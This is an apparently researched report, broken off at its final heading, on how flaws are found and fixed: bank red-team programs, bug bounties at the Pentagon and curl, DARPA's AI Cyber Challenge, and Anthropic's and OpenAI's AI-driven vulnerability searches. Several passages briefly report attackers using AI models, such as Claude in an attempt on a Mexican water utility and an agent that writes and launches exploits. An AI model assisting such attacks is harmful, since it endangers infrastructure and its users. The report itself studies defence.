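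The Bank of England has run a program called CBEST since 2014. Testers study the criminals and foreign states most likely to attack a particular bank, then imitate their attacks on the bank's live systems. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators publish a summary of the results each year. The same problems keep appearing, most of which NSA hackers would have recognized in 1997. They include weak passwords and access controls, unpatched or badly configured systems, staff whom a caller can trick, and monitoring that misses an intruder.

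Banks may be learning from the tests even though, in general, they still have the same kinds of weakness. Each tested firm has to agree on a repair plan with its supervisors, and testers may have to work harder every year to get in. But the summaries don't name the firms or compare a firm's latest test with its previous one, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular bank has improved, though its supervisors can.

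The European Union has made such tests compulsory for its most important financial firms. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025, and detailed rules on testing came into force that July. A firm selected by its regulator must normally undergo a test every three years, with at least twelve weeks of active attack on live systems. Afterward the attackers and defenders review the test together, and the firm sends the regulator a plan for repairs. The three-year cycle should provide the repeated measurements missing elsewhere, although most second tests under the law will not be due before 2028.

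One of the few retests with public results concerned licenses for radioactive material. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that its undercover investigators had obtained a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then tightened its checks. In a second test, published in 2016, regulators rejected two of the GAO's three applications and granted the third. The tighter checks had apparently helped, but three applications are too few to estimate how often a fraud would succeed, and even one success is serious because the material could be used in a dirty bomb.

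### Rebuilding attacks with AI

Retests are rare partly because they are expensive. When an organization is attacked, others that might be next usually get a written description of the attack. To check whether their own defenses would hold, they need specialists to rebuild it, and it can have a hundred steps. This can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), from the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). A company that has paid for this work has little reason to share the result.

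PNNL's researchers built an AI agent that reconstructs attacks, using Anthropic's model Claude. A defender describes an attack in ordinary English, and the agent rebuilds it and runs it against an isolated copy of the target. The defenders then strengthen the copy and run the attack again.

The team tried this on a simulated water treatment plant that PNNL helps run for CISA. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports PNNL's estimate that the agent rebuilt an attack in three hours instead of several weeks. PNNL's own announcement makes the bigger claim that three hours was the time needed to defend the plant. Anthropic's version is easier to believe, because strengthening a real water plant may involve buying equipment and waiting for a quiet period to install it.

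The comparison is also rough. Nobody seems to have timed a human team on the same attack, and both organizations had reason to want a good result. The agent still needed human guidance, and PNNL recommends testing it next on other kinds of system. But the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 in the summer of 2025, and it is far behind today's best models, so a current agent would probably do better.

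Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that an unknown group had used Claude to try to take over a water utility in Mexico, during a campaign that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Researchers at the security firm Dragos found that the model had quickly made sense of industrial equipment despite little prior knowledge of it.

PNNL's method starts from a description of a past attack, so it is better suited to checking repairs than to finding weaknesses nobody has thought of. However, most organizations neglect to check repairs. If a replay takes an afternoon, a water company could run one after every major change to its systems instead of waiting years for the next red team, though it would still need someone to install the patches.

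## Bug bounties: Hack the Pentagon and curl

In a bug bounty, an organization invites anyone who accepts its rules to look for flaws and pays only those who find them, whereas it chooses its red team and pays it whether or not it gets in. In the spring of 2016, the US Department of Defense spent $150,000 on a bounty called Hack the Pentagon, learned of 138 flaws in its public websites and fixed them all. The small team behind curl, a tool that moves data across the internet, also ran a successful bounty for several years, until people began sending it convincing but bogus reports written by AI. The team stopped paying in January 2026. Since then, outsiders have reported real flaws faster than ever, for free, and the team has struggled to keep up.

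### How a bounty works

Suppose a storage company wants to know whether thieves could get into its building. It offers $50 for any faulty padlock on the ground floor and $1,000 for any way past the main gate. These limits are the scope of the bounty. The company also promises not to call the police on anyone who follows the rules, because tampering with a stranger's locks is normally a crime. A student finds that one padlock opens with a sharp tug and reports it. An employee tries the padlock, checks that nobody has already reported it, and pays her $50, but someone still has to replace the padlock.

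If the company had instead hired a locksmith for ten hours, it would have had to pay him even if he found nothing. In a bounty, the searchers bear the risk of finding nothing. Twenty people may spend a weekend at the building, and only the student earns anything. This makes the search cheap for the company. The bounty also attracts people with unusual skills whom the company would never have thought to hire.

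But the company can tell the locksmith to check every door, including the boring ones, and it learns something useful if he checks forty and finds them all sound. Bounty hunters go where they expect to earn the most for their time. Most will try the padlocks because that is easy, and a few will study the gate. Nobody will check the roof hatch because it is out of scope, though a thief could still use it. If nobody reports a way past the gate, the company can't tell whether the gate is strong or $1,000 was too little to interest anyone who could beat it.

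Some finders can also sell to other buyers. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day, as Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro note in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). Such buyers pay for a reliable exploit that nobody else has, which takes far more work to produce than a report that a software maker can act on. Few bounties can match those prices, so bounties mostly attract people who want the flaw fixed or would rather not do the extra work.

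### The Pentagon's pilot

The Defense Department's pilot, the first bug bounty in the US government, ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016. It covered five public-facing websites, and participants had legal consent to use only specific techniques, according to the Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016). The department hired HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organizations, to recruit participants, and 1,410 people signed up. The first report arrived after 13 minutes. Within six hours there were nearly 200, according to HackerOne's *Hack the Pentagon*.

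Participants submitted 1,189 reports. HackerOne sorted them so that the department's staff could concentrate on the valid ones, and 138 of them, about 12 percent, were both valid and unique. The fact sheet doesn't give the number of duplicates and mistakes among the other 1,051. That breakdown matters because there were probably few easy flaws left if participants kept finding the same ones, but there may have been many more to find if most of the rejected reports were simply wrong.

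About half the money went to the hackers, or roughly $540 per flaw. One of them earned $15,000 by reporting several flaws (Claims Journal, 2016). Only about 250 people submitted a report, so the department owed nothing to the other 1,100 or more who had registered.

The US Digital Service (USDS), a government technology unit whose Pentagon team ran the pilot, put the total cost at less than $1,100 per flaw. USDS's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* also cites a Defense Department estimate that an outside firm would have charged about $1 million for a similar audit. That comparison is weak because nobody commissioned the audit, and the $150,000 covered only the contract, not the government staff who joined daily calls and stood by to make repairs.

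USDS makes a better comparison with the department's earlier penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a system. It notes that those tests had missed all 138 flaws, so the bounty clearly added to them. But the bounty was not necessarily the better method, because the testers may have found other flaws that the department fixed before the hackers arrived.

A little more than a month after the pilot ended, Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced that the department had fixed every flaw (the Belfer Center's *Pentagon's First Bug Bounty Exceeded All Expectations* reproduces his remarks). A repair team was ready from the first day and worked on flaws as the reports came in. Britain's health officials had no such team after Exercise Cygnus, though a website is also much easier to fix than a shortage of hospital beds.

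The pilot's main limit was that it covered only five public websites, a small part of the Defense Department's systems. It provided little evidence about the security of the command networks that the NSA's hackers had broken into in 1997.

### A permanent program without rewards

In November 2016 the department followed the pilot with a permanent disclosure program, which lets anyone report a flaw in its systems without fear of prosecution. The program offers recognition but no cash, according to The Record. By April 2026 it had received 59,698 submissions from 5,749 people, and its staff had judged 33,086 of the submissions actionable, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026).

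Many people will evidently report flaws without pay if they know they won't go to prison for it. About 55 percent of the disclosure program's submissions were actionable, compared with 12 percent valid in the pilot. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the pilot counted only the first report of each flaw. The disclosure program also runs all year and covers far more systems than the pilot's five websites. A bounty may still be better for concentrating attention on one system for a few weeks.

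The program handled about 300 reports a month before COVID-19 and about 2,000 a month in fiscal year 2021, its busiest period, when hackers were stuck at home. AI had nothing to do with that increase, and the number later fell back. From October 2025 to April 2026, while AI-written reports were overwhelming curl, the Pentagon program received between 232 and 409 submissions a month. The difference may be that curl publishes its source code, so anyone can give it to a model, while most of the Pentagon's systems can only be probed from outside.

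Other organizations are still learning to do this. In July 2026 the NSA (2026) joined CISA and agencies from Japan and the Netherlands in publishing guidance on setting up a disclosure program and working with outside researchers.

### curl's bounty and the false reports

Programs use curl to fetch and send data. It is in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that it has about thirty billion installations. No company owns it, and the project is not a legal entity. Stenberg has worked on it full time since 2019, and companies pay for his work and that of a few colleagues by buying support contracts.

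The curl project started its bug bounty with HackerOne in April 2019. By the time the program closed, it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of more than $1,100 each. Stenberg thought it had been "quite successful" and had made curl better.

False reports became a serious problem in 2025. People submitted AI-generated reports without checking them. These reports described dangerous flaws in fluent technical language, and maintainers had to work through the code to find out that the flaws did not exist. Most of the AI-generated reports that curl received were "pure nonsense", according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

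A bounty encourages careless reports when they take little time to write. Suppose a project pays $500 for a valid report, and a careless one has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. Each careless report then earns $5 on average. If it takes two hours to write, hardly anyone will bother. If a chatbot writes it in a minute, somebody can send a hundred in an afternoon and expect to make $500. The maintainers need perhaps an hour to check each report, so they spend a hundred hours to get one repair. The sender has no reason to care about those hours because the work falls on the project.

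The curl project stopped the bounty at the end of January 2026. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said bounties give people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith. The maintainers also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who wasted their time. Joshua Rogers, who had become well known for finding bugs with AI, supported the closure.

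Stenberg thought AI could be useful for this work. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. The people who sent them had usually checked that the problem was real, which the careless reporters had not done. Stenberg now advises people to start with a short explanation in their own words, then provide a reproducer (a script or small program that triggers the flaw) and, if possible, a patch. He thinks anyone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences should study it more before reporting it.

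### After the rewards ended

In late February Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially". He couldn't be sure that ending the rewards had caused this, because the project had at the same time moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying rewards.

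Then the reports came back, and they were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. About 15 or 16 percent described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the AI-written nonsense began arriving. More of the remaining reports identified an ordinary bug. Nearly every report showed signs of AI.

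Better models probably did more to improve the reports than ending the bounty did, though ending it may have driven away people who were only after money. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, which curl's decision can't have caused. The poll doesn't show how many of those projects paid rewards. Still, curl received more reports after it stopped paying than ever before, so many people must have had other reasons to send them. Some probably wanted the credit, and others were testing their tools on famous software.

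Valid reports took more work than false ones. The maintainers can close a false report once they see the mistake in it. For a real vulnerability, Stenberg has to judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and discuss all of this with the finder. He wrote in *Daniel's week* (2026) that the team received 18 reports in one 24-hour period in May, as many as it used to get in two months. Later that month, his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

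The team took July off from vulnerability reports. The maintainers rested and went back to reviewing new features, and Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. As an issuer of CVE identifiers, the project was supposed to respond to some critical reports within 72 hours, but Stenberg decided to accept the risk. No emergency came up in July, but on 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the first high-severity flaw in curl since 2023. In rare circumstances, the flaw could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours, shortened its release cycle by two weeks and shipped a fix on 14 October. If Tong had found the flaw in early July, the team might not have read the report for a month.

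Since 26 October, curl has also asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and has kept only the more serious ones private. Over the last few years, more than 90 percent of submissions had been below high severity. Stenberg hopes outsiders will help assess reports and check patches, and he accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. This seems a reasonable trade, because other people are now more likely to find the same flaws, so keeping minor ones private protects users less than it used to. Somebody could mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it, but Stenberg considers this unlikely because people who report flaws almost never understate them.

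In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers' verdicts show how AI reports have changed:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The one finding that was completely wrong included a recommended patch that would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 identified something worth fixing, unlike the nonsense of 2025. The model still misjudged ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, many of them in combinations of settings that no real user is likely to choose. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so they would have confirmed a somewhat higher share under the old rules. Stenberg was grateful for the bugs but thought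 the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg. The bounty had taken almost seven years to produce 87.

### AI-assisted researchers who earned rewards

Other people were still earning bounties with AI in 2026, and their methods help explain why curl had received so many bad reports. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes Slyp, an AI agent that searches commercial software for flaws without access to its source code. Slyp found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows. The researchers reported all of them to Microsoft and have so far received 23 CVE identifiers and $203,000 in bounties.

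The researchers also compared Slyp with two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on a set of Windows components with 64 vulnerable functions. Slyp identified all 64, Codex 61 and Claude Code 49. The gap was wider when the agents had to prove that a flaw was real by making the program crash. Slyp succeeded in 67.5 percent of cases. The general agents never did until the researchers gave them Slyp's specialized tools, which made them competitive. So a person using an ordinary agent might have correctly suspected a flaw but been unable to prove it, and a maintainer could not easily have told that report from an invented one.

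Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SEC-bench Pro* to test whether AI agents can reproduce 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and in the parts of Chrome and Firefox that run code from websites. While building it, they came across two new flaws in Chrome's engine, and one flaw in Firefox's that somebody had already reported. Google paid them a $20,000 reward for one of the Chrome flaws.

Both teams were security researchers who knew how to check a result, and people rarely write papers about bounties they failed to win. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what an average person with a chatbot would earn. It does show that a program would lose valuable reports if it banned AI, and that requiring proof would work better.

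### How other programs have responded

Unlike curl, Google increased its bounty payments, which reached a record of more than $17 million in 2025, over 40 percent more than in 2024, according to Pesoli and colleagues. It later adjusted its rewards and bonuses for Android and Chrome to favor the kinds of report most valuable in an era of AI. A buyer would normally do this when minor findings become plentiful, since it has less reason to pay for reports that people will send anyway.

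Curl could have tried the same thing by paying only for serious flaws. But large rewards might have tempted people to exaggerate, and each exaggerated claim would still have needed checking. Google can hire people to do that, but curl has only a handful of maintainers, so it was probably sensible to stop paying altogether. Several other open-source projects followed curl's example by taking time off in the summer of 2026.

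### Whether repair is now the bottleneck

Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI has made suspected flaws easy to find, and that the ability to check them, repair them and release the fixes is now scarce. In their simple model, the cost of each accepted repair is the total cost of searching, checking, preparing patches, and reviewing and releasing them, divided by the number of reports that turn out to be real.

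Suppose a search costs $1,000 and produces 100 reports. Checking each report takes an hour, repairing each real flaw takes eight hours, and labor costs $100 an hour. The table compares the costs in three cases: 15 reports are real, 15 are real and the search is free, and 30 are real and the search still costs $1,000.

| | 15 real flaws | 15 real flaws, free search | 30 real flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
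| Searching | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Checking | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Repairing | $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| Total | $23,000 | $22,000 | $35,000 |
| Cost per repair | $1,533 | $1,467 | $1,167 |

Making the search for vulnerabilities free hardly changes the work needed to repair each one. Better reports reduce the work per repair but increase the total by half, which may be more than a small project can handle. This is roughly what happened to curl in 2026.

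Organizations with more money have coped much better. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 alone. Mozilla had built AI into a system that also removes duplicates, tracks bugs and tests patches. The Pentagon's repair team also kept up with its hackers in 2016. So repair capacity is scarce mainly where many people depend on software that few are paid to maintain.

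Discovery has not become easy in general. The best agent in *SEC-bench Pro*, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reproduced 58 percent of the known flaws. Newer models will probably do better, but the agents only had to reproduce flaws that people had already found. At curl, outsiders sent in hundreds of reports during 2026 before Tong found the one high-severity flaw. Minor flaws are now easy to find in curl, but serious ones still seem to take a good deal of searching, so rewards for them may still be worth the money.

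Even a prompt fix doesn't protect people who haven't installed it, as the NCSC found in Britain. Many of curl's users don't know that their car or television contains it, and they have to wait for the manufacturer to send an update.

Bounties do little about this, because they pay the person who finds a flaw but usually not the person who fixes it. Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts so the project can hire more developers. He kept serving paying customers during the July break and thought this might persuade worried companies to sign up, but none did.

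## AI-assisted discovery: the AI Cyber Challenge and Project Glasswing

In 2026, AI companies began searching open-source software for flaws themselves, hundreds of projects at a time. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws, and as far as the company knew, maintainers had patched 629 of them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had earlier run a smaller search whose results are easier to judge because the organizers had planted a known number of flaws in the code.

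### From a suspicion to a patch

A program that prints conference badges sets aside room for names of up to 20 letters, but the programmer forgot to check the length. A longer name overwrites whatever the computer has stored next to that space. A model that reads the code may spot the missing check and suspect a flaw, but another part of the program may already reject long names. So the model writes a test that enters a 30-letter name into an isolated copy of the program. If the copy crashes, the flaw is probably real.

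A person then considers whether a stranger could enter a name, how much harm that could do, and whether somebody has already reported the same flaw. The model also drafts a patch that rejects long names. It repeats the test to see whether the crash is gone, then runs the program's ordinary tests to check that the patch hasn't broken something else, such as the handling of names with hyphens. The program's maintainers decide whether to accept the patch.

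The test matters because sound code is far more common than flawed code. Say a program has 10,000 functions (short, separate pieces of code), and 10 of them are flawed. A model flags 9 of the 10, but it also flags 2 percent of the sound functions, which is about 200. A reviewer who spends an hour on each of the 209 reports will need more than five working weeks to confirm the 9 flaws. If a test reproduces 8 of the 9 and lets through 2 of the false alarms, she has 10 reports to read and can finish in a day or two. She misses one real flaw, which the model described correctly but couldn't trigger.

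### A contest with planted flaws

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that could find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs, according to *SoK* (2026), a later study of the contest. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, reports that the rules prohibited human help and that teams earned points for proving that a flaw existed as well as for patching it.

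In the August 2025 final, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code for 63 planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the flaws, or 86 percent, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They patched 43, or 68 percent of the total, and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent.

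Because the organizers planted the flaws, they could also count the nine that every system missed, which is rarely possible in ordinary searches. Such counts can still be wrong. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, which raised the share found from 77 to 86 percent even though the systems had found no more flaws.

The AI Cyber Challenge teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models and found 72 different flaws, including 18 real ones that nobody had planted, so each flaw cost about $5,000. This is cheap for a serious flaw, though it leaves out the two years the teams spent building their systems. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and noted that bug bounties can pay up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. That comparison is misleading because a single flaw could account for several tasks. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage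 Presentation*, the $152 was the cost of one successful submission, which could be a proof, a patch or an assessment of a bug report.

The results on the 18 real flaws give reason to doubt that the headline score would hold for other code. The systems wrote patches for 11 of them, all in Java programs, and for none of the six in C. They did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws. The numbers are small, and nobody knows how many other real flaws the systems missed.

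Planted flaws may also be easier to find than many real ones, because a contest needs flaws that a machine can prove, for instance by making the program crash. A theater's website that accepts an order for minus three tickets, and pays the customer for them, doesn't crash. Finding that flaw requires understanding what the theater is trying to do. The 86 percent was also the combined result of seven systems, and an organization that used only one would probably have found less. On the other hand, the teams used models from 2025, and current ones would almost certainly do better.

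After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams up to $200,000 each for finding and fixing flaws in important software outside the contest. Most bug bounties reward only the discovery. DARPA also tracked how the teams dealt with the software's maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found 83 flaws by March 2026.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated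 tests had run five million times without catching it.

Anthropic instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The plan was to let defenders search their own code for vulnerabilities before attackers had a tool as good.

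In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water and healthcare among the industries added. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. On 6 October, the company opened its most capable models, including a newer version of Mythos, to any security professional who qualifies for one of three levels of access.

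The restriction therefore lasted about six months, but the partners' lead was probably shorter, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and also came close to the limit of AISI's test. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the announcement, since partners pay for the model once their free use runs out. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

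Even a short lead helped organizations that could repair their own code. Anthropic published the first results on 22 May, in an update titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity. Together the partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws, though Anthropic didn't say how many they had fixed.

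### Thousands confirmed, hundreds patched

Anthropic itself used Mythos to search open-source software and publishes the running totals on a dashboard. The May figures come from the company's update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
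| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch has doubled, but the number without one has grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. The first total may include duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company found many among its reports in the autumn and stopped counting them. The company may also have missed some patches, because maintainers often fix a flaw without announcing it.

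Anthropic has hired six outside security firms to check the findings. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2 percent as real. That rate is far higher than curl's maintainers saw in 2025, but it covers only a sixth of the suspected flaws, and Anthropic gives priority to those it thinks are most serious. The rate also includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix because nobody could reach them in practice. Curl's maintainers, for example, classed most of the reports from Anthropic's scanner as ordinary bugs.

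Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 flaws that the firms had confirmed. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates, but the company says that many remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. Anthropic and its reviewers know about these flaws, but they are still unrecognized by the people who could fix them.

The waiting list is also an information hazard, because anyone who stole it would learn about many unrepaired flaws. Until the disclosure deadline passes, Anthropic withholds the details and publishes a "hash" of each finding, a string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can use the hash to check that the description hasn't changed.

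Delay also makes rediscovery more likely. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, pointed to a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The security company AISLE had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that by September, the public entries included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. These reports wasted some effort but left users no worse off, whereas rediscovery by an attacker is dangerous.

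Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also compared severity ratings. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. Anthropic's own figures from May also suggest overrating, since reviewers had confirmed the high rating for only 62.4 percent of the flaws they checked. AISI's engineers had the same problem with their own platform. A maintainer who can't rely on the ratings has to read every report to find the urgent ones.

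Garrity also found discrepancies in the records. In early September the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched by maintainers, but the detailed ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The ledger had gone about three months without an update. Schneier had complained in the spring that there was "something fishy" about the data and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The company has since published more detail, but outsiders can't check most of the findings until the flaws are safe to describe.

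Maintainers were working on these flaws. Anthropic found that the serious ones that had been patched took two weeks to repair on average, and several maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that scanned their own code with a similar Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. They had paid staff and didn't need to wait for a volunteer.

### OpenAI's approach

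OpenAI runs a similar effort called Daybreak. Like Anthropic, it gives access to its strongest security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to defenders whose identity and purpose it has verified. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) calls patching the new bottleneck, describing the problem in almost the same terms as Anthropic.

OpenAI's program for open-source software, Patch the Planet, began in June 2026 and focuses more on repair. Engineers from Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's contest, first ask a project's maintainers what help they want. AI models then look for flaws, and other models try to reject false alarms and duplicates. An engineer reproduces each remaining finding, reconsiders its severity and usually helps write the patch. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says that engineers checked every finding by hand before sending it because even the best models still produced many false positives.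 By comparison, 3,225 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

The extra care limits how many projects OpenAI can help. Anthropic has sent reports to 680 projects, while OpenAI began with 19. curl was among the first to join OpenAI's effort. In the first five days, the engineers found hundreds of issues and merged dozens of patches. OpenAI gave only these rough totals, so nobody can calculate a repair rate to compare with Anthropic's. Still, a small project is probably better off with a few finished patches than with a long list of flaws.

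OpenAI also reports that its scanning product, Codex Security, had covered more than 30,000 codebases by June. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and the software had automatically classified about 500,000 more as fixed. The count marked by people is more trustworthy, but neither count comes with a breakdown by severity, so they can't show how much danger the repairs removed.

One small episode is better evidence that such a search can stop an attack. Six entrants had registered to attack Firefox at the spring 2026 Pwn2Own, a contest with prizes for hacking popular software. OpenAI's staff found a flaw in Firefox while testing GPT-5.5, and Mozilla patched it two days before the contest. Five of the six entrants then withdrew, and nobody broke into Firefox. If OpenAI is right that the patch made them withdraw, several hackers had planned to use the same flaw, and one patch blocked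 them all.

### More flaws found and more flaws used

Google's researchers counted 5,045 newly published software flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. By September the year's total had passed 67,000, and experts expected about 96,000 by the end of the year (Greig, 2026). AI is a large part of the reason for the increase, though public records rarely show how a flaw was found.

These totals count discovered flaws, so they can rise even while software is getting safer. They also depend on which reports are included. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, uses only flaws reported by 21 major organizations in its own analysis, to keep out unreliable submissions. No public total includes the flaws that Anthropic and others have found but not yet disclosed.

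Software makers have released more patches as well. In May, one update from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual. Linux versions before 7.0, which came out in 2026, fixed about 500 catalogued flaws on average, while version 7.2 fixed more than 1,500, according to a Russian news report, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). Canonical, which publishes a popular Linux distribution, moved to updates every two weeks because AI was finding so many bugs (Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026)).

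Judging whether people are safer requires looking at the flaws that attackers actually use. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) provides Google's figures, and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) provides VulnCheck's. VulnCheck's count is larger partly because it combines reports from dozens of sources and includes flaws in many add-ons for small websites.

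| | Google | VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | January to August | January to June |
| New flaws published | Monthly number doubled | Up 45% on the previous six months |
| Flaws exploited | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 | 495, up 10% on the previous six months |
| Exploited flaws compared with new flaws | 0.23% | 1.4% |

In both counts, discovery has grown much faster than exploitation, but exploitation has grown too. Google's figures average about 18 exploited flaws a month in 2026, up from 11 in 2025. Exploited flaws that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months. The falling percentage of flaws exploited is little comfort, because the unused flaws don't reduce the harm to victims of the others.

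Google's researchers think most of the growth came from flaws that already had a patch. They suggest attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the patch fixed. But the split appears more even in their own averages, where zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month and would account for about three of the seven extra exploited flaws. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI (Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*). Google may have stopped the attackers before they could use it widely.

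A patch protects the people who install it, but announcing it can put everyone else in more danger because attackers learn about the flaw too. Something like this happened in February 2026 with a flaw in BeyondTrust, software that companies use to manage computers remotely. An AI agent built by another company, Hacktron AI, had discovered the flaw. Within four days of the public announcement, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and within a week there were five more.

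The BeyondTrust case is unusual. Garrity identified 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which is about the same as the rate for all flaws. They had exploited one of the 126 that came from Anthropic's search. Google found that AI-discovered flaws were more dangerous on average, and that half of them could let an attacker run code on a victim's machine, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. This may be because researchers tend to use AI on the most sensitive software.

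VulnCheck's figures on how quickly flaws are exploited are mixed. Among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to first attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. However, the number exploited within a month stayed at about 200, as in the two years before. Garrity concluded in July that AI's effect had been "real but modest", which was fair given the evidence he had.

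His data ended in June and Google's in August, both before the rise in AI-driven attacks that the NCSC reported in Britain. In November, Google described a system that wrote and launched attacks on already patched flaws without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Attackers now need little time or skill to exploit a published flaw, so the benefit of finding flaws first increasingly depends on how fast people install the fixes.

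Installing updates in a hurry is risky too. CISA's guidance now calls for patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days, which leaves a hospital or a power company little time to test whether an update will break its other software. An outage caused by a bad update can do as much harm as a minor attack. Google's and VulnCheck's counts leave out these outages and the number of people each attack hurt, so the counts can't show whether society as a whole became safer in 2026. Firefox users who install its updates are probably safer, but an organization that still runs last year's software is probably in more danger than it was then.

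### Whether the flood has peaked

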